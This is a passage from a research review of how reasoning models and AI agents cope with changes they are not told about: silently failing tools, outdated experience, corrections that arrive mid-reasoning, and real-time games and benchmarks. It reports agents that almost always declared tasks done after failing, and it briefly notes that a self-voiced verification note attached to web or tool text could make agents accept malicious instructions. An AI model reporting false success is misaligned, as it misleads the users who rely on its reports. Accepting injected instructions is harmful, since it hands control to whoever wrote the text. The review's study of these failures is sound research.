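| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 performed best, mainly because it called tools from several groups on the same request. The added instruction removed the problem for the two stronger models but helped the other two only slightly.

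Ye's examples of the models' reasoning show how an agent can reason about a failure without learning from it. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried two tools from its usual group and wrote "All failed." It then drafted an email proposing a time taken from the output of a time-zone tool. MiMo-V2.5 reasoned at more length when the switch came. It wrote several times that its tools had failed and increased its calls from three to eight, but it used only the two familiar groups. In a small test with two models, a more informative error message saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable didn't help them adapt either. Ye ran the models at medium effort where the provider allowed it, so the test can't show whether more or less thinking would have helped.

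An agent can notice a change more easily when a tool fails visibly. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that accept an outdated request but carry it out incorrectly without reporting an error. For example, an agent schedules an event and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", which the service later renames "guests". When the agent uses the old name again, the service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores an event without participants.

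The researchers compared agents that had done an earlier task on the current version of a service, agents that had done it on another version, and agents that had done no earlier task. They tested six models.

| What the agent could learn from the tool or its documentation | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
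| The tool's own definition lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |

In both situations, the agent did worse with outdated experience than with none. In the second, it succeeded less than half the time even though the right field name was in its context. When the documentation was complete, 347 of 348 failed runs with outdated experience ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

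Xu and colleagues also searched the text, including reasoning, that agents wrote before first changing the stored data. Where such text existed, agents mentioned a plan to check the documentation in 69% of runs without experience, 6% with current experience and 9% with outdated experience, so they barely distinguished between current and outdated experience. They were more likely to refer to what had worked before. In one run, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent noticed that a field had vanished from the tool's definition but used it anyway, explaining, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

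Agents did worse when they had more experience with the old version, succeeding 46% of the time after one earlier task and 26% after ten. The experience did less harm when agents received it as saved notes rather than as the full conversation, which is consistent with *SWE-Shift*, where removing old dialogue helped.

### What happens when agents think more

Only a few studies vary the amount of thinking and measure something close to noticing. The most encouraging result comes from *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, which classifies what agents do in their reasoning at different effort levels. At higher effort, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning drawing conclusions from information they already had, and a larger share looking things up, interpreting results, verifying and recovering from problems. More thinking can therefore lead to more checks, which the first step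 requires, but the analysis doesn't show that these checks would catch a change. The effect also depends on the model. As described earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro made fewer tool calls at high effort and read less of its shared workspace.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests whether agents asked to fix a bug that doesn't exist recognize this and leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. The total rise of 4.3 points is smaller than the margin of error on each figure, which is about 7 points. Changing the prompt helped more. The study attributes the problem to how the task is framed, because agents need to know that doing nothing is an acceptable result.

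In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), agents had to find their way through mazes and work out what the switches in them did. Extended thinking raised the number of solved mazes only from 27 to 30 out of 45. According to the study, the model had to flip a switch and see what happened. If it never flipped one, it lacked the evidence to reach the right conclusion, however long it thought.

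Claude also thought less after a move that changed nothing (a median of 234 tokens) than after one that made progress (579 tokens). Some difference is natural, because a move without effect gives a model less to interpret. But such a move is also a sign that the model has misunderstood its surroundings, so this might have been when Claude most needed to think.

None of these studies compares the same agent in slow and fast modes on a task that changes partway through without the agent being told. The small gains on the bug and maze tests give little reason to expect that more thinking will reliably make an agent check for changes, even if it sometimes does.

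### Requiring a check

Developers can require a check instead of relying on thinking to prompt one. Xu and colleagues tried several methods of getting agents with outdated experience to notice the new version of a tool. The table shows success rates with complete and incomplete documentation, though the researchers didn't test every method with both.

| Added to the final task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
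|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| New version number and update notice | 50% | Not tested |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | Not tested |
| The same instruction next to the user's request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Telling agents that the tool had changed barely helped, but telling them to read the documentation worked almost perfectly, though only when the instruction came next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the result was more dependable because it checks what the tool did, but it took more model calls. Agents made 6.5 calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three when their experience was current.

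A service can also return the stored result after every change, even if the agent doesn't request it. This raised success from 45% to 79% and needed 4.6 calls per task. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a result that showed the mistake but didn't correct it. Longer thinking might fix these failures, since the missing information was then in the agent's context, but Xu and colleagues didn't vary how much the agents thought.

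## What happens when new information arrives while the model is still thinking?

In the tests so far, agents mostly learned of a change between actions, if they learned of it at all. A correction can also arrive during a long stretch of thinking, when the model has already worked out part of a solution from the wrong facts. A model in fast mode rarely has this problem because it starts answering at once.

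Some products already let users intervene while a model is working. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking can show its plan in advance so that users can redirect it mid-response. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes a button for adding information to a running query. But outside researchers can't edit the hidden reasoning of such models, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

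### Interrupting a recorded chain of reasoning

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the main study. The researchers recorded a model's full reasoning on a problem, cut it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue from there. They named a typical failure for each kind of interruption.

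| Interruption | What the researchers inserted | Failure | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | A marker that ends the thinking, in some runs with the opening of the answer | Leakage: reasoning continues inside the answer | Answers up to ten times longer |
| Request to hurry | A sentence in the model's voice saying that the user wants an answer soon | Panic: thinking ends almost at once | Accuracy down by up to 30% |
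| Correction | New details of the problem, labelled as an update | Self-doubt: the model questions the correction and returns to the old problem | Accuracy down by up to 60%, partly from self-doubt |

The main open-weight models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and Magistral Small 1.2. The math problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The coding problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks that took GPT-OSS more than six minutes each on average.

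To create the corrections, the researchers had GPT-5 alter each problem and then write an update that restored the original. They checked every example by hand. One original problem asks for the greatest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 and a third side of whole-number length, and the answer is 31. The altered version has two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length, and asks for the least perimeter, which is 22. A model that receives the correction halfway through has therefore been working on a rather different problem.

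After the correction, the problem is the same as the original, so the model's ordinary score on the original shows roughly how well it would do if it started again. If it scores lower than that when it continues, the difference is the accuracy lost by not restarting.

The models might have memorized the answers to these well-known problems. When they received only the altered versions, they almost never gave the original answers, so they weren't simply reciting from memory. They could still have recognized a problem once the update restored it, which would make the results too favorable.

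### What a model can answer when someone stops it early

Computer scientists call a procedure "anytime" if it can be stopped at any moment and still give an answer, and if its answers tend to improve with more time. Wu and colleagues found that the models mostly behaved this way, answering more accurately when stopped later. One of the few exceptions was Magistral, which did slightly better on coding when stopped late in its reasoning than when allowed to finish.

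A user who waits longer will usually get a better answer but may occasionally lose a correct one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared answers from different points in the same reasoning. When the answer at one point was correct, answers from later points were wrong 0.8% to 9.6% of the time on AIME 2026, depending on the model, and 10% to 17% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of these reversals are due to chance, but when the researchers stopped models at random points and sampled eight answers at each, they found more reversals than chance would predict.

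On AIME and LiveCodeBench, models that were told to stop reasoning early often continued reasoning in the answer itself, which could become ten times its normal length. Forcing the model to begin its final answer immediately made mathematics answers shorter but less accurate. It had little effect on coding, because the models reasoned in the comments of their programs. For example, one program's comments include "So I'm stuck again" in a long back-and-forth about when a road is essential to a shortest route.

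The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered before reasoning. When asked for a woman's age in a word problem, it gave 12, then worked through the problem step by step and gave 24. Software that took the first answer would have recorded the wrong one.

Because of leakage, a limit on thinking tokens doesn't reliably limit cost or delay. As with the hybrid models described at the start, only the total output shows how much a model has reasoned.

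### Requests to hurry

A model asked to hurry can still finish its reasoning, but more briefly. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally shortened their output, while Magistral's hardly changed. Accuracy held up on the easier mathematics sets but fell by as much as 30% on harder tasks.

Wu and colleagues count a run as panic if the model ends its thinking after using less than 1% of its remaining context. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 27% of runs when the request came at the 10% point, 31% at the 30% point and 5% at the 90% point. Changing the threshold barely affected these rates, and human labels for 50 runs matched the rule in 90% of cases. The researchers attribute most of the lost accuracy to panic, though they give the share as up to 80% in one place and over 90% in another.

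In one example, a lottery player picks four numbers out of ten, and the task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize given that she won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. GPT-OSS had already found the 115 and was checking it when the request arrived. It stopped thinking at once and wrote a solution that was correct until the last line, where it simplified (1/210) ÷ (115/210) to 1/105. A little more checking might have caught this arithmetic error.

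Asking a model to hurry can also make its output longer. When the request came at the 90% point, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they discussed the request.

### Why a model rejects a genuine correction

Corrections did the most damage, especially late ones. The paper illustrates self-doubt with a coding problem in which a jury gives each band a score. The scores first range from 0 to y, but the update changes the range to 1 to y, which matters because the program has to count possibilities. If y is 5, the update reduces the possible scores for each band from six to five, and the possible combinations for two bands from 36 to 25.

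The system prompt included a notice that updates might arrive and an instruction to use them. After the update, the model's reasoning went back to the original problem, which gave the range as 0 to y, and cited the user's new range of 1 to y. It also included the calculation that the new range would give y possible scores. But it kept returning to the conflict between the two ranges and ended with a wrong answer.

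When corrections arrived 30% of the way through, a classifier based on GPT-5 attributed roughly 80% of the errors that followed to self-doubt. This can't be true of every model, because GPT-OSS showed very little self-doubt. A late correction also leaves more work to redo, and a model may accept the new facts but keep a result it calculated from the old ones.

Doubt is often useful, however. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine open models. The models usually recovered. They expressed doubt more often right after almost any insertion, even a correct step written by another model, and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers instead rewrote the earlier reasoning in a more confident style, the models expressed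 less doubt and made more mistakes. Adding "Wait" after an insertion improved recovery, by about 20 percentage points for irrelevant reasoning inserted near the start.

The two studies' results are consistent if models check inserted text against the original problem statement. This check would lead a model to reject false steps, as it should, but also genuine corrections to the problem, because they are meant to contradict the statement. To accept a correction, the model has to recognize that it comes from someone entitled to change the problem, which is harder when the correction appears in the middle of the model's own reasoning.

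### A note in the model's own voice

Wu and colleagues found a simple partial remedy. They surrounded the correction with a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying that the user had sent an update, that the model had verified the update's source, and that the updated reasoning followed. In the jury example, the model then accepted the new range, concluded that each band could get y scores, and revised its earlier analysis.

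This note removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH500 but only reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3 remained especially unreliable on coding. A paraphrase of the note worked about as well. The researchers also tried ending the thinking and sending the correction as a new user message, which is closer to how a chat product would normally work. This did slightly better than inserting the bare correction and slightly worse than the note.

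The note's weakness is that it suppresses the model's doubt even though the model hasn't verified anything. Experiments by von Recum and colleagues suggest that doubt protects models from false insertions, so developers should add the note only when the software has confirmed that the message came from the user. If the same note accompanied text from a web page or a tool, it could make an agent more likely to accept a false or malicious instruction.

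### Larger models and shorter reasoning

Larger models were generally better at using corrections. Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its original accuracy even on easy problems, while the 8B and 32B versions kept their accuracy on the easy sets but lost some on AIME. Small models also leaked more reasoning into their answers.

Using a larger model didn't prevent panic. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of runs in the hurry test, compared with 30.7% for the 20B version. A 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 shortened its reasoning more than the 8B version did and lost a lot of accuracy on AIME when the request to hurry came early. Larger models may follow instructions more closely, in which case panic comes from taking the request too literally.

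All three failures remained when Wu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to think in brief notes, a method called Chain of Draft, even though this left less reasoning to interrupt. When the model was told to stop at the 30% point, its answers were 1.4 times their normal length on AIME and 6.3 times on LiveCodeBench. Panic was also more common on AIME than with the model's usual reasoning, occurring in 13.1% of runs instead of 3.8%.

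### From single answers to agents

These problems each need only one answer and no tool calls, but an agent that has already acted on a request must also repair its earlier work when it accepts a correction. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web agents on 165 tasks by adding, revising or withdrawing part of the request. In one task, the agent had to compare walking and driving times to a university, and the user added partway through that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. The simulated investors described earlier made a similar mistake when they adopted a new goal but kept the old stocks.

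For agents, a late interruption isn't always worse than an early one. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and on 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Pages an agent has already found may remain useful after the request changes, while a calculation from the wrong numbers usually doesn't. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 30% to 24% when the message came later.

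Zou and colleagues conclude that late interruptions hurt smaller models in general, but their evidence is weak. The published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 at the three later interruption positions are identical to DeepSeek's in every category of website, so one set is probably a copying error. The study also has no runs in which the agent receives the complete request at the start, so it can't show how much the interruption itself lowers the success rate.

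Neither study tests a fast mode on the same updates, although that comparison matters most here. Suppose a slow mode solves 80% of problems when undisturbed, but a late correction makes it fail on 60% of those. It would then solve only 32%, fewer than a fast mode that solves 40% of the corrected problems from scratch. If the correction made it fail on only 10% of those, it would still solve 72%, well above the fast mode's 40%. Researchers could find out which mode does better for a given model by starting its fast mode on the corrected problem when the correction arrives.

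Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 Mini with its built-in reasoning off, but they asked it to write out its thinking in the answer because they couldn't edit its hidden reasoning. All three failures appeared. The model performed far below its normal reasoning ability in this setup, so the result is weak evidence about either its fast or its slow mode.

### Training models to accept updates

Most reasoning models learn from problems that stay the same, so they get little practice at changing direction. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents on questions that change during the search. For example, an agent looking for the team a basketball player belonged to finds the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user then asks how many countries the team has played in. The agent has to keep the team's name but answer the new question. Agents without this training often found the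 evidence for the new question but answered the old one.

The table gives the percentage of final answers that exactly matched the correct answer when the question changed. The ordinary training used the same method and a similar amount of data, but kept each question fixed.

| Model | Before search training | Training with fixed questions | Training with changing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 11.1% | 31.3% |
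| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8% | 15.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.8% | 35.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.7% | 36.6% | 44.6% |

Training with changing questions helped every model and didn't reduce any model's average score on ordinary searches. Training with fixed questions raised the 7B model's ordinary search score from 27.3% to 44.0% but made the model worse at following a change.

Seeing more multi-part questions doesn't fully explain the gain. Thakur and colleagues trained other agents on the same sequences of questions but presented each sequence all at once. These agents scored 17.3% with Qwen2.5-3B and 34.3% with Qwen3-4B, well below the agents that had practiced with interruptions.

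The new questions arrive between search steps rather than in the middle of a thought, the models are small, and the study doesn't compare fast and slow modes. Still, it suggests that models handle updates poorly partly because of how developers train them, and that different training can improve this without reducing ordinary performance. Wu and colleagues propose similar training for interrupted reasoning, with penalties for leakage, panic and self-doubt, but haven't carried it out.

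### Continue or start again?

Continuing usually takes fewer tokens than starting again. On coding problems, when GPT-OSS received corrections with the explanatory note, its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of an uninterrupted run, even when the corrections came late. Starting again at the 90% point would bring the total to about 190%, because the first 90% would be wasted. Starting again at the 10% point would waste only the first 10%, so continuing saves much less.

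Tokens already spent are gone either way, so only the remaining cost should affect the choice. Let *c* be the cost of continuing as a fraction of the cost of starting again. Continuing then costs less per correct answer if

*c* < success rate when continuing ÷ success rate when starting again

Suppose starting again takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, while continuing takes 4,000 and succeeds 50% of the time. Here *c* is 0.4 and the ratio of success rates is 0.625, so continuing uses fewer tokens per correct answer, 8,000 instead of 12,500. But it produces wrong answers half the time. If nobody will notice a wrong answer, starting again is probably the better choice.

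If a test can reliably catch failures, as it often can in coding, a developer can let the model continue and restart it only when the test fails. In the example, this takes 9,000 tokens on average, fewer than restarting every time.

Late corrections save the most tokens but also tend to cause the largest losses in accuracy. GPT-OSS on coding was a favorable case, because with the note its accuracy barely depended on when the correction came. For a model like Qwen3-8B on the same tasks, starting again is safer.

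Newer software makes it easier for a model to continue its reasoning when new information arrives. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a voice assistant that pauses when it receives new speech, keeps its partial reasoning in memory and then continues, with no change to the model's weights. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) presents a way for existing models to take in new text while they think and write. These methods get the information to the model sooner, but the model still has to accept it and redo the affected work.

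An agent can also choose something between these two, such as discarding its current reasoning but keeping the results of its searches and tool calls, which often took the most time to collect. In *SteerSearch*, leaving outdated reasoning in the context lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points, but leaving in finished answers to earlier questions as well lowered them by 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 7.5 for Qwen3-4B. Removing the dialogue from before the change also helped the coding agents in *SWE-Shift*. A sensible default after a major correction is therefore to restate the whole task in a new message, keep the findings that still hold and remove any draft answers. Restarting the whole job is riskier for an agent than for a model solving a mathematics problem, because the agent may already have made a booking or sent an email, and restarting doesn't undo that.

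## What happens when the world moves on during the thinking?

In the interruption experiments, the problem changed only when the researchers changed it, and the model then received the new facts as text. An agent in a live setting often gets no such message. It observes its surroundings, thinks, and acts on what it saw, and it may learn only afterward what changed in the meantime. The time between an observation and the resulting action is the agent's latency. Thinking increases this latency, so even correct reasoning can produce a plan that suited the situation when the thinking began but is wrong by the time it ends.

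Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, give a small example from Snake, a game in which the player steers a moving snake toward food. The model chose to turn left, which was safe when it read the board. Its answer took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By then the snake was further down the board, where turning left led into a fatal decoy.

An agent can also fail because it is still thinking when it needs to act. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) call this a "real-time error", as opposed to a "logic error", in which the agent takes a bad action. They tested small models on Frogger, a game about crossing a road between moving cars. At the fastest setting, the cars moved every 50 tokens. A model trained without a clock lost every game to real-time errors. A model trained with a cap on its thinking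 always moved in time, but lost 76% of its games to logic errors.

### Gaia2's timed tasks

Gaia2, the simulated smartphone benchmark whose clock runs while the model thinks, has a group of 160 tasks in which timing matters. In one, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. An action due at a set time counts as on time if it comes no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

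GPT-5's success rate fell from 5.2% at minimal effort to 2.3% at low effort and 0.0% at high effort, or about 25, 11 and 0 successes in 480 attempts at each setting. High effort was its best setting on most other groups of tasks. GPT-4o, a much weaker model that doesn't do extended reasoning, succeeded in 5.8% of attempts. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, with 8.1% without thinking and 8.5% with it, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 7.3%.

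Froger and colleagues then repeated the test without counting the time models spent generating text. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet without thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The tasks and models were the same, so GPT-5 could evidently work out what to do on about a third of the tasks but had been too slow to pass any of them. It still failed the other two-thirds, so latency wasn't the only difficulty.

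The researchers caution that rate limits and server downtime can also make an agent miss a deadline, so the scores partly reflect how well providers were running their services in 2025. They also note that some tasks require several actions within a short period, while the test software allowed only one tool call per step.

Limiting models to one call at a time seems to matter little. When Froger and colleagues let models make several calls at once, Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5% and GPT-5's at minimal effort rose from 5.2% to 6.7%. GPT-5's score at low effort fell from 2.3% to 1.0%, although its runs were on average 207 seconds shorter. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The benchmark's timing doesn't seem to be the problem either. *SCLATE* (2026) reran 50 Gaia2 tasks, half of them timed, and found that the median gap between an event's scheduled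 and actual delivery was 0.9 seconds and the largest was 2.0 seconds.

### Three games with a clock that counts tokens

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures time in tokens so that server speed doesn't affect the comparison. In its Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the most lenient setting to 4,000 at the strictest. If the agent has no move ready, the game applies a default one.

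In Freeway, the first of three games, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, the apples disappear after a while, and the snake dies if it hits an obstacle or itself. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner who follows a separate script. By default, the player keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake and stands still in Overcooked. Scores range from 0 to 1.

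The fast agent was DeepSeek's V3, which chose one move per step. The slow agent was R1, a related model trained to reason, which reasoned for as long as necessary and then carried out a series of planned moves.

With 8,000 tokens per step, V3's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. It answered in time but didn't look far enough ahead. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest food and was trapped three moves later.

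R1 had the opposite weakness. On games of medium difficulty, it scored 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step but 0.05 with 4,000. In one game, it steered the snake into a wall because its plan didn't account for the distance the snake had covered while R1 was reasoning.

V3 and R1 were trained differently, so Wen and colleagues also tested, on the hard games, DeepSeek-V3.2, which can run with thinking on or off. The table gives averages over the three games, and its last column shows the results for a system that uses both modes at once.

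| Models and difficulty | Tokens per step | Fast agent | Slow agent | Both together (AgileThinker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1, medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| V3.2, hard | 32,000 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| | 16,000 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| | 8,000 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| | 4,000 | 0.42 | Below 0.01 | 0.39 |

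Thinking nearly doubled V3.2's score when it had 32,000 tokens per step, made almost no difference at 16,000, and ruined its play at 8,000. The model and the games stayed the same, so whether thinking helped depended only on how fast the world moved compared with how long the model thought.

These games are also very slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasted more than six minutes. When the researchers used a real clock with six-minute steps, R1 was still too slow to keep up, averaging 0.05 compared with V3's 0.39.

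### Why cutting R1 short doesn't work

Forcing R1 to stop thinking and choose a move before each step ends did not solve the problem. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, R1 scored 0.01 on the medium games, compared with 0.39 for V3. R1 typically begins by restating the rules and working out where everything will be, and it settles on a move only near the end. If the software stops it partway, it usually has no usable move, and the game applies the default. V3 can answer within the same limit because it uses far fewer tokens.

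R1 made useful moves mainly when its reasoning finished within the limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.29 on the medium games and beat V3 at Overcooked, 0.66 to 0.37. Shortened reasoning is therefore not always worse than none, but the limit has to be long enough for the model to finish most of its reasoning.

Training can shorten the reasoning. In the Frogger experiment, the model that had practiced with a cap won 97% of games when the cars moved every 400 tokens, but only 28% when they moved every 200. Schneider and colleagues also trained a model to act without reasoning, and the models trained to reason under a time limit matched or beat it even with 50 tokens per step. So some reasoning can be worthwhile under severe time pressure if the model has learned to keep it short.

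### How AgileThinker plans and reacts at once

AgileThinker, the system that Wen and colleagues propose, runs R1 and V3 side by side. R1 is the planning thread and V3 is the reacting thread. At each step of the game:

1. R1 continues its reasoning about the situation it saw when it started, even if the game has since moved on.
2. Shortly before the step ends, V3 receives the current situation and the reasoning R1 has written so far, finished or not.
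3. V3 chooses a move. Its prompt describes R1's reasoning as guidance that may be out of date, so V3 can depart from it.
4. The game moves forward and R1 goes on thinking. According to pseudocode from the Stanford SALT Lab, it starts again from the current situation once it has completed a plan.

Importantly, V3 doesn't have to wait for R1 to finish its plan. In the game of Snake where V3 trapped itself, R1 had worked out that eating the nearest food would lead to a collision, but it was still thinking when the snake had to move. In AgileThinker, V3 could read that warning and steer toward safer food.

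AgileThinker, which combines thinking and non-thinking modes, scored 0.50 on the hard games, compared with 0.15 for V3 alone. With 4,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.05 for R1 alone. The combination helps little when one of the modes already suits the pace of the game. With V3.2, thinking alone did slightly better than AgileThinker at 32,000 tokens per step, and no thinking did slightly better at 4,000. AgileThinker helped most between those two settings.

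Running two models takes more computation than running one. With steps of 8,000 tokens, AgileThinker worked best when V3 could use up to about 2,000 tokens per step in Snake and Overcooked and 5,000 in Freeway. Since R1 generates text throughout the step, V3 adds up to 25% to the output in the first two games and up to 63% in Freeway. V3 also has to read R1's growing reasoning at every step. In one test, the two models took turns, so that together they generated no more tokens than a single model would. The average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, so most of the benefit remains without the extra computation.

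The method also needs the planner's raw reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Wen and colleagues could pass only finished plans to the fast agent. On Freeway with 4,000 tokens per step, this combination scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the fast agent alone and 0.05 for the slow one alone.

AgileThinker did much worse in the experiments by Schneider and colleagues, who built it from Qwen3-4B. When they shortened the steps from 400 tokens to 50, it lost 60% of its reward on familiar tasks and scored well below the models that had trained under time pressure. Their steps were at least ten times shorter than those of Wen and colleagues, and their model was much smaller. The result is consistent with the earlier one and suggests that AgileThinker needs a capable fast model and enough time for that model to use the plan.

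Schneider and colleagues insert each new observation into the model's reasoning as it thinks. In Snake with 200 tokens per step, this raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 for a model already trained with a time limit. With 100 tokens per step, the score rose only from 0.54 to 0.57, perhaps because the model had too little time to use the observations.

### Newer models still lose time by thinking

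The models in Gaia2 and the Real-Time Reasoning Gym are mostly from 2025. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning a live auction or reserving a cinema seat before someone else takes it. The table shows the average of three runs on a real clock, along with the average time per decision.

| Model | Success, low effort | Success, high effort | Seconds, low effort | Seconds, high effort |
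|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.0% | 42.7% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% | 24.7% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 10.7% | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15.3% | 9.3% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.7% | 10.0% | 3.4 | 3.5 |

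High effort lowered the success rate of six models by 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points and raised it by at most 1.3 points for the other three. With only 50 tasks, the difference for any one model could be due to chance. But when the researchers paused the world during thinking, high effort helped all six models they tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 62% to 70%. More thinking still improved the models' decisions, but when the world kept moving, the delay typically canceled or outweighed the benefit.

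Thinking sometimes helps an agent more than the delay hurts it. In a third version of the test, every 64 tokens took one simulated second, regardless of the speed of the provider's servers. High effort lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%.

Tang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to review the runs that failed on the real clock. It attributed 19% of the failures it could classify to thinking too long when time was short. In a game of Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had 10 seconds to move but kept rechecking the coordinates. It spent 12.5 seconds on its first decision and ran out of time.

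### How much would faster hardware help?

An agent's thinking time is roughly the number of tokens it generates multiplied by the time per token. Faster hardware reduces the time per token, and researchers can estimate its effect by slowing the world down instead. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) did this with 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Running a game at one-sixteenth speed gives the model about as much time as hardware 16 times faster would.

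At its xhigh effort setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57% at 64 times slower. It passed 75% when the games paused while it thought. One of the researchers, seeing the games for the first time, passed 9 out of 20 at normal speed.

Much faster hardware would therefore remove a large part of the problem, but not all of it. At xhigh effort, Astra still scored 18 points lower when the games ran 64 times slower than when they were paused. Faster hardware would also make slow thinking more valuable. At low effort, Astra passed 8% of the games at normal speed, 42% at 64 times slower and 58% when paused. Xhigh effort raised those pass rates by 1, 15 and 17 points respectively.

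Slower tasks need a smaller speedup. In *Realtime-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 at low effort succeeded on 30% of tasks when it could generate 32 tokens per simulated second and on 56% when it could generate 128, close to its 62% with no delay. Gaia2's deadlines are looser still. It allows 25 seconds of lateness, enough for a model to write about 530 tokens at the speed Wen and colleagues measured for DeepSeek. Hardware ten times faster would allow 5,300 tokens, enough for a fair amount of thinking. But the problem would return if developers used the extra speed to let models think for longer.

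Agents need to make good decisions as well as fast ones. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a small model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when they paused for it to think. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Most of the 13 models they tested answered in under a second, but none averaged more than 16.6.

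An agent can also do its slow thinking when delay does no harm. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, though GPT-6.1-sol took no part in the live play. A voice assistant can think while the user is still talking, but *Never Stop Thinking* reports that this hides the delay only if the thinking fits into the time available. On school mathematics problems, the thinking fit 88% of the time for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 52% for one with 4 billion.

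An agent that can program can also take its time writing a script that then reacts quickly on its behalf. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, it passed 31% of the games at normal speed instead of 9%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. This works less well when a program can't reliably pick out the important details on the screen, or when the agent can't prepare for what will happen. Similarly, in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, R1's programs played Freeway well but did poorly at Snake, which has no simple winning procedure.

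## When is the gain in accuracy worth the extra cost?

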